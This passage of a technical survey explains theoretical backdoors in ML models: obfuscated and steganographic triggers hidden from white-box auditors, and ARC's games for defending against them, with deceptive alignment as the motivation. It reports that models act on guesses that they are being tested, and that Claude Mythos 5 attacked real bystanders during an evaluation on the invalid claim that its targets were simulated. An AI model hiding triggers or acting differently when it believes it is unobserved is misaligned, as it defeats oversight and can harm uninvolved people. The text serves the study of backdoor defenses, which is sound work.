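Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest companies have good reasons to obfuscate. Many developers keep their weights secret because weights reveal how a model works and can leak training data. With obfuscation, a developer could hand over the weights and let customers run the model on their own machines, much as Microsoft distributes Office as machine code without the source code. They acknowledge that this would not stop attacks that use only a model's answers, such as trying to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

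Bogdanov and colleagues object that these clean models are contrived and less natural than the ones in their own theorem. Nobody currently produces such models. A company might want to produce them to protect its trade secrets, but a client doesn't have to accept one. The IRS could insist on an unobfuscated network, and then the theorem wouldn't guarantee that Eve's backdoor stays hidden. The theorem is best read as a warning to clients who would accept an obfuscated model to protect the supplier's trade secrets.

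### Secret strings in prompts

The classifier attack hides its trigger in the least significant digits of the input, but text has no such digits. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function that can hide a string of bits in a prompt and later recover it. Under this extra assumption, they prove that an efficient defender with access to all the weights cannot distinguish a backdoored language model from a clean obfuscated one. When a prompt contains the secret string, the backdoored model behaves exactly like a malicious language model of the attacker's choice.

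How noticeable the trigger is depends on the steganography, which the paper leaves to others. In its example, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a misspelled one for 1. A random 128-bit secret would then need 128 suitable words, about 64 of them misspelled, which most readers would notice. A better scheme could use choices between synonyms. But the formal definition requires only that the bits be recoverable, not that the altered prompt look natural or keep its meaning. The theorem therefore establishes that the model looks clean, but the trigger might still be conspicuous.

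The language-model version also lacks the signature check, so someone who recovered the secret from one triggered prompt could use it in others. Kalavasis and colleagues leave protection against this to future work because it isn't clear which part of a text should count as the message to sign.

### Triggers that testers cannot find

Developers often look for dangerous behavior by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. A backdoor is unelicitable if no efficient defender can find an input that activates it, even after reading every weight. According to Eggen and colleagues, the backdoors of Draguns and colleagues are unelicitable because compiled transformer modules carry out cryptographic operations inside the model.

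Password storage works on a similar principle. A well-designed website keeps only a scrambled version of each password, so a thief who steals the file can check guesses but cannot work backwards. At a trillion guesses per second, the thief would need about $10^{19}$ years to try every possible value of a random 128-bit secret. A red team would do no better against a backdoor with a secret of that size, however inventive its prompts.

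Undetectability is usually a stronger property than unelicitability. If an activated model does something recognizable that clean models never do, any efficient way of finding triggers would also expose backdoored models, so an undetectable backdoor must be unelicitable. An unelicitable backdoor can still be detectable, because a defender may see the check for a trigger without being able to find an input that passes it. Eggen and colleagues point out that the transformer construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability. The 2022 signature backdoor is likewise unelicitable but visible in the weights.

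An unelicitable backdoor can exist only if one-way functions exist. Eve must be able to produce a model together with an input that activates its backdoor, while nobody can efficiently recover such an input from the model alone. Generating hard problems along with their solutions in this way requires one-way functions. P ≠ NP is not known to be enough, because it would guarantee only that some instances of a problem are hard, and Eve needs the instances she generates to be hard. Kalavasis and colleagues reject a design based on logical satisfiability puzzles for much the same reason. The backdoor in a transformer with a built-in cryptographic function is unelicitable only if that function is secure.

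| | Obfuscated classifier | Obfuscated language model | Transformer with a cryptographic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Kalavasis and colleagues | Kalavasis and colleagues | Draguns and colleagues |
| What the defender may see | All weights | All weights | All weights |
| What no efficient defender can do | Tell it from a clean obfuscated classifier | Tell it from a clean obfuscated language model | Find an input that activates the backdoor |
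| Main assumptions | One-way functions and iO | One-way functions, iO and a way to hide bits in text | Security of the built-in cryptographic function |
| Main cost | Obfuscating the whole network | Obfuscating two language models together | Extra circuitry in the weights |

A defender can't feasibly find an input that triggers an unelicitable backdoor, but can still edit the weights or reject the model. An unexplained block of cryptographic logic would be a good reason to reject it, at least while language models without backdoors don't need one.

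Kaneko classifies this backdoor as one that the attacker writes directly into the weights, so Kaneko's impossibility result for training labels does not apply to it.

### What obfuscation would cost

In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to base iO on well-studied cryptographic assumptions. In theory it runs in polynomial time, but the polynomial can be very large. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, one early family of methods turned a program of size $s$ into one of size about $s^{10.92}$, which later work reduced to $s^5$. A small network with a million weights performs roughly a million multiplications per input. If each takes 100 gates, $s$ is at least $10^8$ and $s^5$ is at least $10^{40}$.

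More recent methods scale much better. In 2025, Ma, Dai and Shi made the required resources grow almost linearly with the size of the circuit and of a proof that the two circuits agree. But these results describe only growth rates, and the constant factors are still enormous.

Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) wrote in the June 2026 revision of *Diamond iO* that iO "remains far from practical". Their method speeds up one slow stage by an estimated factor of at least $2^{118}$, or about $3\times10^{35}$. Earlier schemes repeated an encryption procedure in this stage for every bit of the input. The stage now accounts for less than $10^{-31}$ percent of the estimated time to run an obfuscated program, and decryption takes up nearly all the rest. Even if the improved stage took only a nanosecond, a single run would take more than $10^{24}$ seconds by the same estimate, or about 30 quadrillion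 years.

People have run simplified versions on tiny programs. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a summary of a podcast interview with the developers, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A 4-bit circuit has 16 possible inputs, so if it gives yes-or-no answers, a table of its answers would fit in two bytes.

The early code also left out important parts of the full scheme. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) said that the code encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit, supported only linear operations in the encrypted computation, and used parameters that might be too optimistic for security.

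The developers belong to PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. Their 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*, set a target of at least 64 input bits by the third quarter of the year and described this as the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table. Sixty-four bits can hold eight letters of plain text, while a grayscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels takes 6,272 bits and a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15,600.

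Suegami and Bottazzi (2025), in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, are fairly optimistic about the engineering. They list a few concrete components that are still missing, such as a practical way to compute a pseudorandom function on encoded data. But they take their scheme's security assumptions as given. One of these assumptions is new, and another belongs to a family that researchers have already partly broken. Suegami described changes that should block those attacks.

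Nobody could apply the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues to a working language model today. A built-in cryptographic check is more practical, because ordinary computers routinely verify passwords and signatures with very little computation.

### Noise and further training

Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that defenses against their specific attacks are easy to find. A defender could add a little noise to a classifier's inputs, which would scramble the digits that contain the trigger, or have another language model correct the typos in a prompt. The IRS could round every amount to the nearest dollar and put every address in a standard format. But the researchers argue that modified attacks could get past such fixes, as has often happened with backdoors in cryptography, and that their main contribution is to prove that the vulnerability exists.

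The reply is fair about detection, since none of these defenses reveals whether a model has a backdoor. It is less convincing about the attacker's power. Once the IRS rounds to the nearest dollar, Eve can no longer use arbitrarily small changes, and a trigger large enough to survive rounding will be easier for an auditor to see. Rounding also takes the IRS almost no effort, while Eve would have to anticipate it before delivering the model.

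A defender could also try altering the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that most cryptography depends on rigid arithmetic, and small changes in an implementation can destroy its security. This could help the defender if the cryptographic check sits inside an otherwise ordinary transformer, because a damaged check would probably reject every input, so the backdoor would never activate. In an obfuscated network, the useful part of the model is inside the same scrambled circuit, so noise strong enough to break the backdoor would probably ruin the ordinary answers too. Further training might not change the check in either case, given the 2022 proof that an attacker can rewrite a network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

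Backdoors without cryptographic circuitry may be harder to remove. Eggen and colleagues tried to remove their 2026 backdoor by pruning and retraining the network, clipping its weights and adding noise to them. None of these methods disabled the backdoor without making the model unusable. This is evidence against these particular defenses on image classifiers, but no theorem rules out a better one.

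## Why does it matter whether the trigger is random or chosen by the attacker?

Because cryptographic backdoors can defeat a defender who has only the model to examine, Christiano and colleagues study input-level detection, where the defender also sees the input that may be the trigger. How much this helps depends on how the trigger was chosen. If the attacker chooses it, the defender may do no better than random guessing, even when the functions are very simple. If it is chosen at random at the right point in the game, the same functions can be easy to defend.

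### The game move by move

The game uses a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that answer 0 or 1 on inputs of $n$ bits.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ in $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It is valid if
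$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[f^*(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*).$$
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input $x$, or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender then accepts or rejects.

The defender can read the whole function it receives and draw random examples from $\mathcal D$, labeled by that function. A defender given $f^*$ therefore has no access to labels from the original function $f$. The defender wins by accepting $(f,x)$ or rejecting $(f^*,x^*)$, and also wins a backdoored round if $f^*$ is not valid.

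The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy satisfies, for every $\mathcal D$ and every $f$ in $\mathcal F$,

$$\mathbb E_{x^*\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\min_{f^*\in\mathcal F}\Pr[\text{defender wins}]\Big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The defense must therefore handle the attacker's worst-case choice of everything except the trigger, but it only has to succeed on average over random triggers. In the tax example, Eve may choose both the population of taxpayers and the honest model. One filing is then drawn at random, and Eve must reverse the model's verdict on it while changing at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all verdicts.

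Eve needs a method that works for most triggers. If a valid $f^*$ exists for only 10% of them, a defender who accepts everything wins all the clean rounds and 90% of the backdoored ones, or 95% overall.

### Why the order of moves matters

The two conditions for validity are symmetric, so if $f^*$ is a backdoored version of $f$, then $f$ is also a backdoored version of $f^*$. Suppose two models agree on everyone except Smith, whom one flags and the other clears. Someone may have blacklisted Smith in one model or whitelisted him in the other, and without true answers the defender cannot tell which. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a summary by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives this symmetry as the reason for the random trigger. An attacker who could choose the trigger could find two functions that agree on most inputs and pick an input on which they differ.

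A random trigger doesn't help the defender if the attacker sees it before choosing the original function. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class of VC dimension 1, made up of the functions $\mathbb 1_a$ that output 1 only on the input $a$. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs.

The attacker sees $x^*$, declares $\mathbb 1_{x^*}$ to be the original, draws an input $b$ at random and delivers $\mathbb 1_b$. (If $b$ equals $x^*$, the attacker declares a different original.) The two functions disagree only on $x^*$ and $b$, so the attack is valid whenever $\varepsilon$ is at least 2/1,024, or about 0.2%. In effect, the original already had a backdoor at $x^*$, and the attacker moved it to $b$.

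In a clean round, the defender sees a function that singles out one random input, together with an independent random input. The defender sees the same distribution in a backdoored round, so no defense strategy wins more than half the time, however much computing power it uses. An attacker who can choose the trigger freely can do just as well by drawing $x^*$ at random and following the same procedure.

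If the attacker must instead commit to an original function $\mathbb 1_a$ before the trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random, $x^*$ differs from $a$ in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. In those cases, the only function in the class that changes the answer at $x^*$ is $\mathbb 1_{x^*}$. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input. This strategy gives a false alarm only if the random input is $a$, and misses the trigger only if $x^*$ is $a$. With the same functions, inputs and $\varepsilon$ as before, it wins 99.9% of the time.

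Some classes remain defendable even if the attacker chooses the trigger. One example is the class of models that flag every filing with deductions above some cutoff. Two such models disagree only on filings between their cutoffs, so a valid trigger must be among the few filings closest to the cutoff of the model that Eve delivers. A defender who rejects those filings catches the trigger and wrongly rejects at most about $2\varepsilon$ of ordinary filings. The symmetry between $f$ and $f^*$ therefore rules out a defense that works for every simple class, but particular classes may have other features that let a defender identify the trigger.

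### The same problem in poisoned training data

Training data can be ambiguous in a similar way. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, and the resulting image classifier was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The labels were all correct, and hats occur in ordinary photographs. Adding a tennis ball had a similar effect on a classifier trained on unmodified data. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defense has to assume something about the data or the attack, and they assume that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model. The random draw of $x^*$ is also an assumption about the attack.

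Drawing the trigger at random has a precedent in research on poisoning, where an attacker tampers with training examples. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022), the attacker can replace a fraction $\eta$ of the examples and knows which input the learner will be tested on, but that input is still picked at random. A learner with finitely many examples will get some inputs wrong even without an attack, so it can only be expected to be right on most of them.

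If some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error is on the order of $d\eta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. For $d=10$ and $\eta=0.1\%$, that is about 1%. Christiano and colleagues adapted the proof to their own game, although their attacker is more powerful. Kaneko points out that someone who poisons data never chooses the function directly.

Choosing the target at random protects a learner much less when the data are noisy. For example, a learner might see 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predict that the next toss will match the majority. An attacker who knows the next toss can alter the record until most tosses show the opposite result. The number of heads is rarely more than 150 away from 5,000, so altering about 1.5% of the tosses makes the learner wrong nearly every time, compared with half the time on unaltered data.

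Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that learners can limit the damage by randomizing their predictions. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best achievable excess error is then about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, which is 10% for the values above. The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random bits before tampering, because the attacker must fix the distribution of examples before the learner draws those bits.

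### When the attacker picks the input

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reverse the roles of chance and the attacker. Nature fixes the task, and the attacker chooses the input.

| | Random-trigger game | Mitigation game |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution of inputs and the true answers | The attacker | Nature, from a family that the defender knows |
| Who chooses the input | Chance, after the attacker has fixed $f$ | The attacker |
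| Who chooses the altered model | The attacker, from the same class as $f$ and within $\varepsilon$ of it | The attacker, from all models with average error at most $\varepsilon_0$ |
| Noise in the true answers | None | Allowed |
| Who holds true labels | Only the attacker | The defender can sample them, though some methods don't need to |
| The defender's access to the model | White-box | Black-box |
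| What counts as success | Telling $(f,x)$ from $(f^*,x^*)$ | Giving accurate answers that barely depend on which model the attacker supplied |

The mitigation game can safely let the attacker choose any input because the defender doesn't have to say which of two models is the original. If one model flags Smith and the other clears him, the IRS needs a procedure that treats him the same way whichever model it receives, so the symmetry between the models does no harm.

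The defender in Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' work must know something about the task, for example that the true answers are close to a linear function of the input. They call this a security assumption, and their guarantee no longer holds if it is false. Because the trigger is random in Christiano and colleagues' game, their defender needs to know only the class $\mathcal F$, and nothing about the distribution or the true labels.

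A game can also limit the attacker by requiring the inputs to look ordinary. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial defense game in which the task is fixed, the defender trains the model and the attacker sends a batch of inputs. The defender may reject the whole batch as suspicious. To win, the attacker must get the batch accepted and make the model err on more than a $7\varepsilon$ fraction of it, where $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the model's normal error. Defense is easier than in the random-trigger game because the task is fixed, but harder because the attacker chooses the inputs, so Głuch and colleagues regard the two definitions as incomparable.

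### Blacklists, keys and models that notice tests

A random trigger is a poor model of a secret blacklist, because Eve chooses the people on it. A strategy that wins 99% of rounds in the random-trigger game may still lose 2% of the backdoored ones, and those losses could always involve the same taxpayers. Among 100 million taxpayers, that would leave 2 million unprotected. A randomly chosen taxpayer would seldom be one of them, but Eve could choose her whole blacklist from that group. The mitigation game is a better fit because its guarantee covers every input.

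The random-trigger game is closer to a business that sells places on a whitelist. Eve doesn't choose her customers, so she needs a method that works for almost any of them. The comparison is imperfect because people who pay to evade taxes are unlikely to be a random sample of taxpayers.

When a backdoor key works on any input, like the one behind Eve's tax evasion service, the attacker makes the model first and the trigger afterward, instead of the other way around. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define such a backdoor as two algorithms: one produces the model and a key, and the other uses the key to turn any input into a trigger close to it.

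Eve finishes the model first and then makes triggers as she needs them, whereas the attacker in the random-trigger game learns the trigger before altering the model. A random draw from ordinary filings would almost never produce one of Eve's triggers, so a good average result is little evidence of how the model handles inputs made with her key. The mitigation game covers those inputs because its attacker may submit any input.

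Neither game fits a model that changes its behavior when it infers that nobody is testing it. According to ARC, such a trigger would depend on the model's reasoning, not on chance. If $\mathcal D$ represents the situations that arise in training and testing, the dangerous inputs are those that look unlike typical draws from $\mathcal D$. The mitigation game has a related weakness, because the defender checks the model's average error on random samples. If the model can distinguish those samples from real use, the measured error may be a poor guide to its behavior once deployed.

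Current models do act on guesses about whether a situation is real. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5 (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema points out that Anthropic reported little about how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much.

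Mistaking a real situation for a simulated one can also be dangerous. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the task by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A defender could not safely identify the trigger from the model's stated beliefs, which may not be what sets off the behavior.

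ARC suggests several other ways to break the symmetry between the original and backdoored functions:

- The original function must come from training on a dataset. If the attacker may alter part of that dataset, this becomes data poisoning.
- The attacker may choose the trigger, but it must meet a formal condition that is expensive to check.
- The attacker has a limited computing budget.
- The defender can see the steps of the attacker's computation, much as a developer can observe a training run.

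## How is spotting a trigger related to learning the function?

In the random-trigger game, a defender who knew the original function $f$'s answer on the given input could win every time, because a valid backdoored function gives a different answer on its trigger. The defender has no access to $f$, but can try to learn it from the backdoored function's answers, since the two functions agree almost everywhere. Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, this approach is about as good as any defense. With limited time, a defender who can learn a class of functions can also defend it, but some classes are easier to defend than to learn. For other classes, no fast defense exists under standard cryptographic assumptions.

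### Learning and voting

For a class of VC dimension $d$, the best confidence that any defender can guarantee is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ stands for a quantity between two constant multiples of $d\varepsilon$. Guessing already achieves one half. The full proof places the best confidence between $1-15d\varepsilon$ and $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, whenever these exceed one half. For a class with $d=100$, such as the whitelists of up to 100 names, the limits are:

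| Fraction of answers the attacker may change ($\varepsilon$) | Confidence the defender can guarantee | Confidence no defender can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 50% | 50.5% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 50% | 95.05% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 85% | 99.5% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 99.85% | 99.995% |

The guarantee comes from a strategy that repeatedly predicts what $f$ would answer:

1. Draw about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and label them with the suspect function.
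2. Use this batch of examples to predict the label of the given input.
3. Repeat with many fresh batches.
4. Reject the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the suspect function's own answer.

The predictions come from a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Given $m-1$ labeled examples, it predicts the label of a new random input with an error rate of at most $d/m$, for any distribution and any labeling function in the class.

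With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, each batch has 2,000 examples and the error rate is about 5%. A backdoored function disagrees with $f$ on at most one input in 10,000, so at most 20% of batches contain a misleading label. Larger batches would make the predictions more accurate but would be more likely to contain a misleading label. With 20,000 examples, the error rate would fall to 0.5%, but up to 86% of batches could contain one.

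Voting solves the problem of spoiled batches. Because the batches are independent, spoiled ones will rarely make up a quarter of the total. With 2,000 batches, the chance of that is below 0.005%.

Voting does not help on inputs where the predictor usually errs even with a clean batch. If 5% of predictions are wrong overall, at most 10% of inputs can have more than half their votes wrong, so the defender raises a false alarm in at most 10% of clean rounds. In a backdoored round, spoiled batches may account for nearly a quarter of the votes, so ordinary errors in another quarter could be enough to hide the trigger, which can happen for at most 20% of triggers. The two kinds of round are equally likely, so the overall failure rate is at most about 15%.

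This argument works only if the trigger is chosen at random, because the 5% error rate is an average over inputs. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input on which the predictor usually fails.

ARC describes the strategy as distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one) plus ensembling (combining several models, here by a vote). An attacker who can change only a few answers has to choose a function that is unusual for its class. A model trained on a small sample will usually fail to learn the unusual part and give the same output as $f$.

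### An attack that learning cannot stop

The upper limit comes from a simple attack. With $d=100$, there are 100 inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker makes one of them very common and gives each of the other 99 a probability of $\varepsilon$, then chooses an original function $f$ that labels those 99 at random. If the randomly drawn trigger is one of the rare inputs, the attacker switches to the function that differs from $f$ only on that input.

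Flipping one label in a list of 99 random labels doesn't change the list's distribution, so the defender sees the same distribution in clean and backdoored rounds and can only guess. The labels of the other inputs don't help, because they are unrelated to the one that may have been flipped.

For $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, the rare inputs appear in 0.99% of rounds and the defender loses half of those, which gives the 99.5% win rate in the table. If $\varepsilon$ were 1/99, the rare inputs would appear in every round, and no defender could win more than half the time.

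According to ARC, the VC dimension of a neural network is roughly comparable to its number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the guarantee would be better than guessing only if the backdoor affected fewer than one input in 30 billion. ARC considers such small values of $\varepsilon$ reasonable for a behavior that survives training. If the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a more common misbehavior would show up during training and be removed. ARC also says that VC bounds are known to be pessimistic for neural networks. If networks learn from fewer examples than the bounds require, a defense based on learning should improve by the same amount.

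### Averaging over nearby functions

A second strategy works almost as well without learning anything from examples. The defender draws one function $h$ at random from the neighborhood of the suspect function $f'$ and rejects the input if $h$ and $f'$ disagree on it. The probability of drawing each function is

$$Q_{f'}(h)\;\propto\;P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f'|},$$

where $|h-f'|$ is the fraction of inputs on which the two functions disagree, $P$ is a set of starting weights and $m$ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. Christiano and colleagues call this a Boltzmann posterior, after the formula in physics that relates the probability of a state to its energy. If $m$ is a million and the starting weights are equal, a function that differs from $f'$ on one input in a million is 37% as likely as $f'$ itself. One that differs on ten inputs in a million is only 0.005% as likely.

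The neighborhood has to be small enough that most functions in it give the same answers as $f$, but large enough that moving its center from $f$ to $f^*$ makes little difference. If $f^*$ changes at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers, the move multiplies the probability of any $h$ by at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$. With $m=1/\varepsilon$, that is $e^2$, or about 7.4. So if a function drawn from around $f$ would be wrong on the trigger 0.01% of the time, one drawn from around $f^*$ is wrong at most 0.074% of the time, even though the attacker chose $f^*$ with that trigger in mind.

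For suitable starting weights, the resulting confidence is at least $1-O\big(d\varepsilon\log\tfrac1{d\varepsilon}\big)$. The extra logarithmic factor is about 9 when $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, so the guarantee is somewhat weaker than for voting. The defender can also check whether the method suits a particular model by drawing functions from around $f'$ and testing whether they usually agree with $f'$ on random inputs. If they do, functions drawn from around $f$ would usually agree with $f$ too.

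Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising against real backdoors. It takes one draw instead of many rounds of training, and a defender might approximate the draw by adding Gaussian noise to a network's weights. They also hope it could find flaws already in the original function, since the result depends little on which nearby function is at the center.

The theorem does not cover the Gaussian shortcut, because adding noise is not the same as sampling from the Boltzmann posterior. Adding noise to the weights also failed to disable Eggen and colleagues' backdoor without ruining the model.

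### Defenders with limited time

The voting strategy is too slow to run as stated because the 1994 prediction method involves a search that takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues define a class as efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy can reach any desired confidence $1-\delta$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is smaller than one over some polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$. The limit on $\varepsilon$ is necessary because even a defender with unlimited computing power cannot reliably succeed when $\varepsilon$ is large.

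Every class that is efficiently PAC learnable is also efficiently defendable. The proof uses the same vote but makes the predictions with an efficient learner. For 99% confidence, the defender sets the learner's permitted error and its chance of failure to about 0.083% each, then takes 922 votes. Learning errors lower confidence by at most half a percentage point, and spoiled batches lower it by at most another half.

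If the learner needs 100,000 examples to be this accurate, the defense works against backdoors that affect up to two inputs in a million. Larger batches would be spoiled too often unless $\varepsilon$ were smaller, so a class that takes more examples to learn can be defended only against rarer backdoors.

The learner doesn't need the true answers, because the suspect function labels all the examples. If Eve's fraud model belonged to an efficiently learnable class, the IRS could run this defense without auditing any filings. It could then tell whether Eve had tampered with the answer on a given filing, but not whether the original answer was right.

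### Defense without learning

The converse is false, at least in the random oracle model, where every program can consult the same huge table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues define a class of $2^n$ functions in this model. Each function has its own $n$-bit key and looks up its answers in a part of the table that no other function uses.

This class is easy to defend because its functions differ from each other on many inputs. With $n=20$, there are about a million functions and 550 billion pairs. Two random functions disagree on about half of all inputs, and even the closest pair would probably disagree on more than 49%. If all inputs are equally likely, the attacker cannot find a function that differs from $f$ on only a small fraction of them, so a defender who accepts everything wins every round. The full proof extends this to other distributions of inputs, with high probability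 over the choice of table.

Learning the same class is infeasible for large $n$. As with a pseudorandom function, the labels look like coin flips to anyone without the key, and there are too many keys to try.

This example is unsatisfying because the defender wins only because no attack is possible. Christiano and colleagues therefore modify the class so that each function may have one exception, an input whose output is written explicitly in the function's description. An attacker can now always create a valid backdoor by making the trigger an exception, but the defender can read the description and reject any input listed as an exception. The defense therefore works against a real attack, even though the class still cannot be learned efficiently.

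The same separation holds without a random oracle if the functions use a fixed table of random bits, but the table would be exponentially large, so nobody could evaluate the functions efficiently. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table if one-way functions exist. Their proof doesn't immediately cover this case, because two keys of a pseudorandom function might produce nearly identical functions, which would make an attack possible.

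### Circuits that no fast defender can protect

Christiano and colleagues also prove that polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. The attacker changes the answer on a single input out of $2^n$, and even when given that input, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing at whether it is the trigger. The defender in the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues, by contrast, had no suspicious input to examine.

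A defender with unlimited time would almost always win. Describing a circuit with a million gates takes about 42 million bits, so the VC dimension of such circuits is at most about 42 million. With $n=100$ and only one changed input, learning and voting would fail less than once in $10^{21}$ games.

The attack uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. The owner of a key $K$ can produce a punctured key, which gives the function's correct value on every input except a chosen one, $x^*$. An efficient observer who has only the punctured key cannot distinguish the value at $x^*$ from a random bit.

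One standard construction derives all the values from a branching tree of random-looking numbers. The key is the number at the root, and a pseudorandom generator turns each number into two more. After $n$ rounds, every input has its own endpoint. To puncture the key at $x^*$, the owner withholds the numbers on the path from the root to that endpoint and publishes the numbers that branch directly off the path. Anyone can use those to compute every other endpoint. For 100-bit inputs, the punctured key is a list of 100 numbers.

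The attacker's original function is an obfuscated circuit that contains the full key. Once the attacker knows the trigger $x^*$, they build a circuit from the punctured key, write in the wrong answer at $x^*$, and obfuscate the result. Without obfuscation, a defender could read $x^*$ in the circuit.

The proof is a hybrid argument, which gets from the clean case to the backdoored one through a series of changes that no efficient defender can notice:

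| Circuit before obfuscation | Input | Why no efficient defender notices the change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Full key | A fresh random input | This is the clean case |
| Full key | The trigger $x^*$ | The trigger is also a random input, unrelated to the circuit |
| Punctured key, with the correct answer written in at $x^*$ | The trigger $x^*$ | The two circuits agree on every input, so iO hides the difference |
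| Punctured key, with the opposite answer written in at $x^*$ | The trigger $x^*$ | With only the punctured key, the correct answer looks like a coin flip, and so does its opposite |

Only the change in the last row alters any answers. If a fast test could detect it, someone with the punctured key and an unknown bit could write that bit into the circuit at $x^*$, obfuscate the circuit and run the test. The result would help show whether the bit was the function's true value, which would contradict the security of puncturing. Only three changes separate the clean case from the backdoored one, so any test that distinguishes them must detect at least one of the changes with at least a third of its advantage.

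iO is still far too slow for anyone to carry out this attack in practice, but ARC suggests that the attack may not need it. A private puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured key also hides which input the owner removed, might be enough.

### The depth of a leaf

Decision trees are a more natural example of functions that are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one bit. The answers lead to a leaf, which contains the output, and the depth of a leaf is the number of different bits checked on the way to it. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to find the leaf an input reaches and reject the input if that leaf is too deep.

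Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and a backdoor may change the answer on at most a $2^{-60}$ fraction of inputs, about one in $10^{18}$. The defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more.

False alarms are rare because deep leaves receive few inputs. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 30 with probability $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion, so 1,000 such leaves together receive fewer than one input in a million.

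To see why the defender catches the trigger, let $a$ be the depth of the leaf that it reaches in the original tree and $b$ the depth in the backdoored tree. Any input that matches the trigger on all the bits along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the two trees disagree on that input too. There are at most $a+b$ such bits, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. A valid backdoor therefore requires

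$$2^{-(a+b)}\le 2^{-60},\qquad\text{so}\qquad a+b\ge 60.$$

Relative to the original tree, the trigger is a random input, so $a$ is at most 29 in all but about one in a million games. When $a$ is at most 29, $b$ is at least 31 and the defender rejects. Overall, the defender wins more than 99.9999% of the time.

Singling out such a small group of inputs takes many questions. A balanced tree with 1,000 leaves is only about 10 deep, so a leaf at depth 31 stands out. This reasoning assumes the inputs are evenly distributed. If almost every taxpayer gave the same answer to some question, the opposite answer would single out a tiny group immediately, and a trigger's leaf could be shallow. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar methods would work for other functions that divide the inputs into regions and give one answer in each, perhaps even when the inputs are unevenly distributed.

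Whether an efficient algorithm can learn these trees from uniformly random examples is apparently an open question. Efficient algorithms exist for learners who can choose inputs and ask for their labels. A defender who holds the tree can provide those labels, so learning and voting would also work here. But the learning algorithms generally need at least as many labels as there are input bits, while checking the depth takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

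### Defenses that use the model's structure

Christiano and colleagues call the decision-tree defense mechanistic because it uses the way the function computes its answer on the given input. The defender never runs the function on any other input. ARC is interested in such defenses because of deceptive alignment. A defender who trained a replacement for a deceptive model might get another deceptive model, for the same reasons the first one became deceptive. With a mechanistic defense, the defender might instead recognize the part of the model that is active on the trigger but on almost no ordinary inputs.

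One simple mechanistic defense for Boolean formulas would look at each AND or OR gate separately. For the given input, the defender would note which combination of 0s and 1s each gate received, and reject the input if any of these combinations was very rare among random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this defense. The original function is $f=x_nx_{n-1}$, where writing two variables together means AND. The backdoored version is

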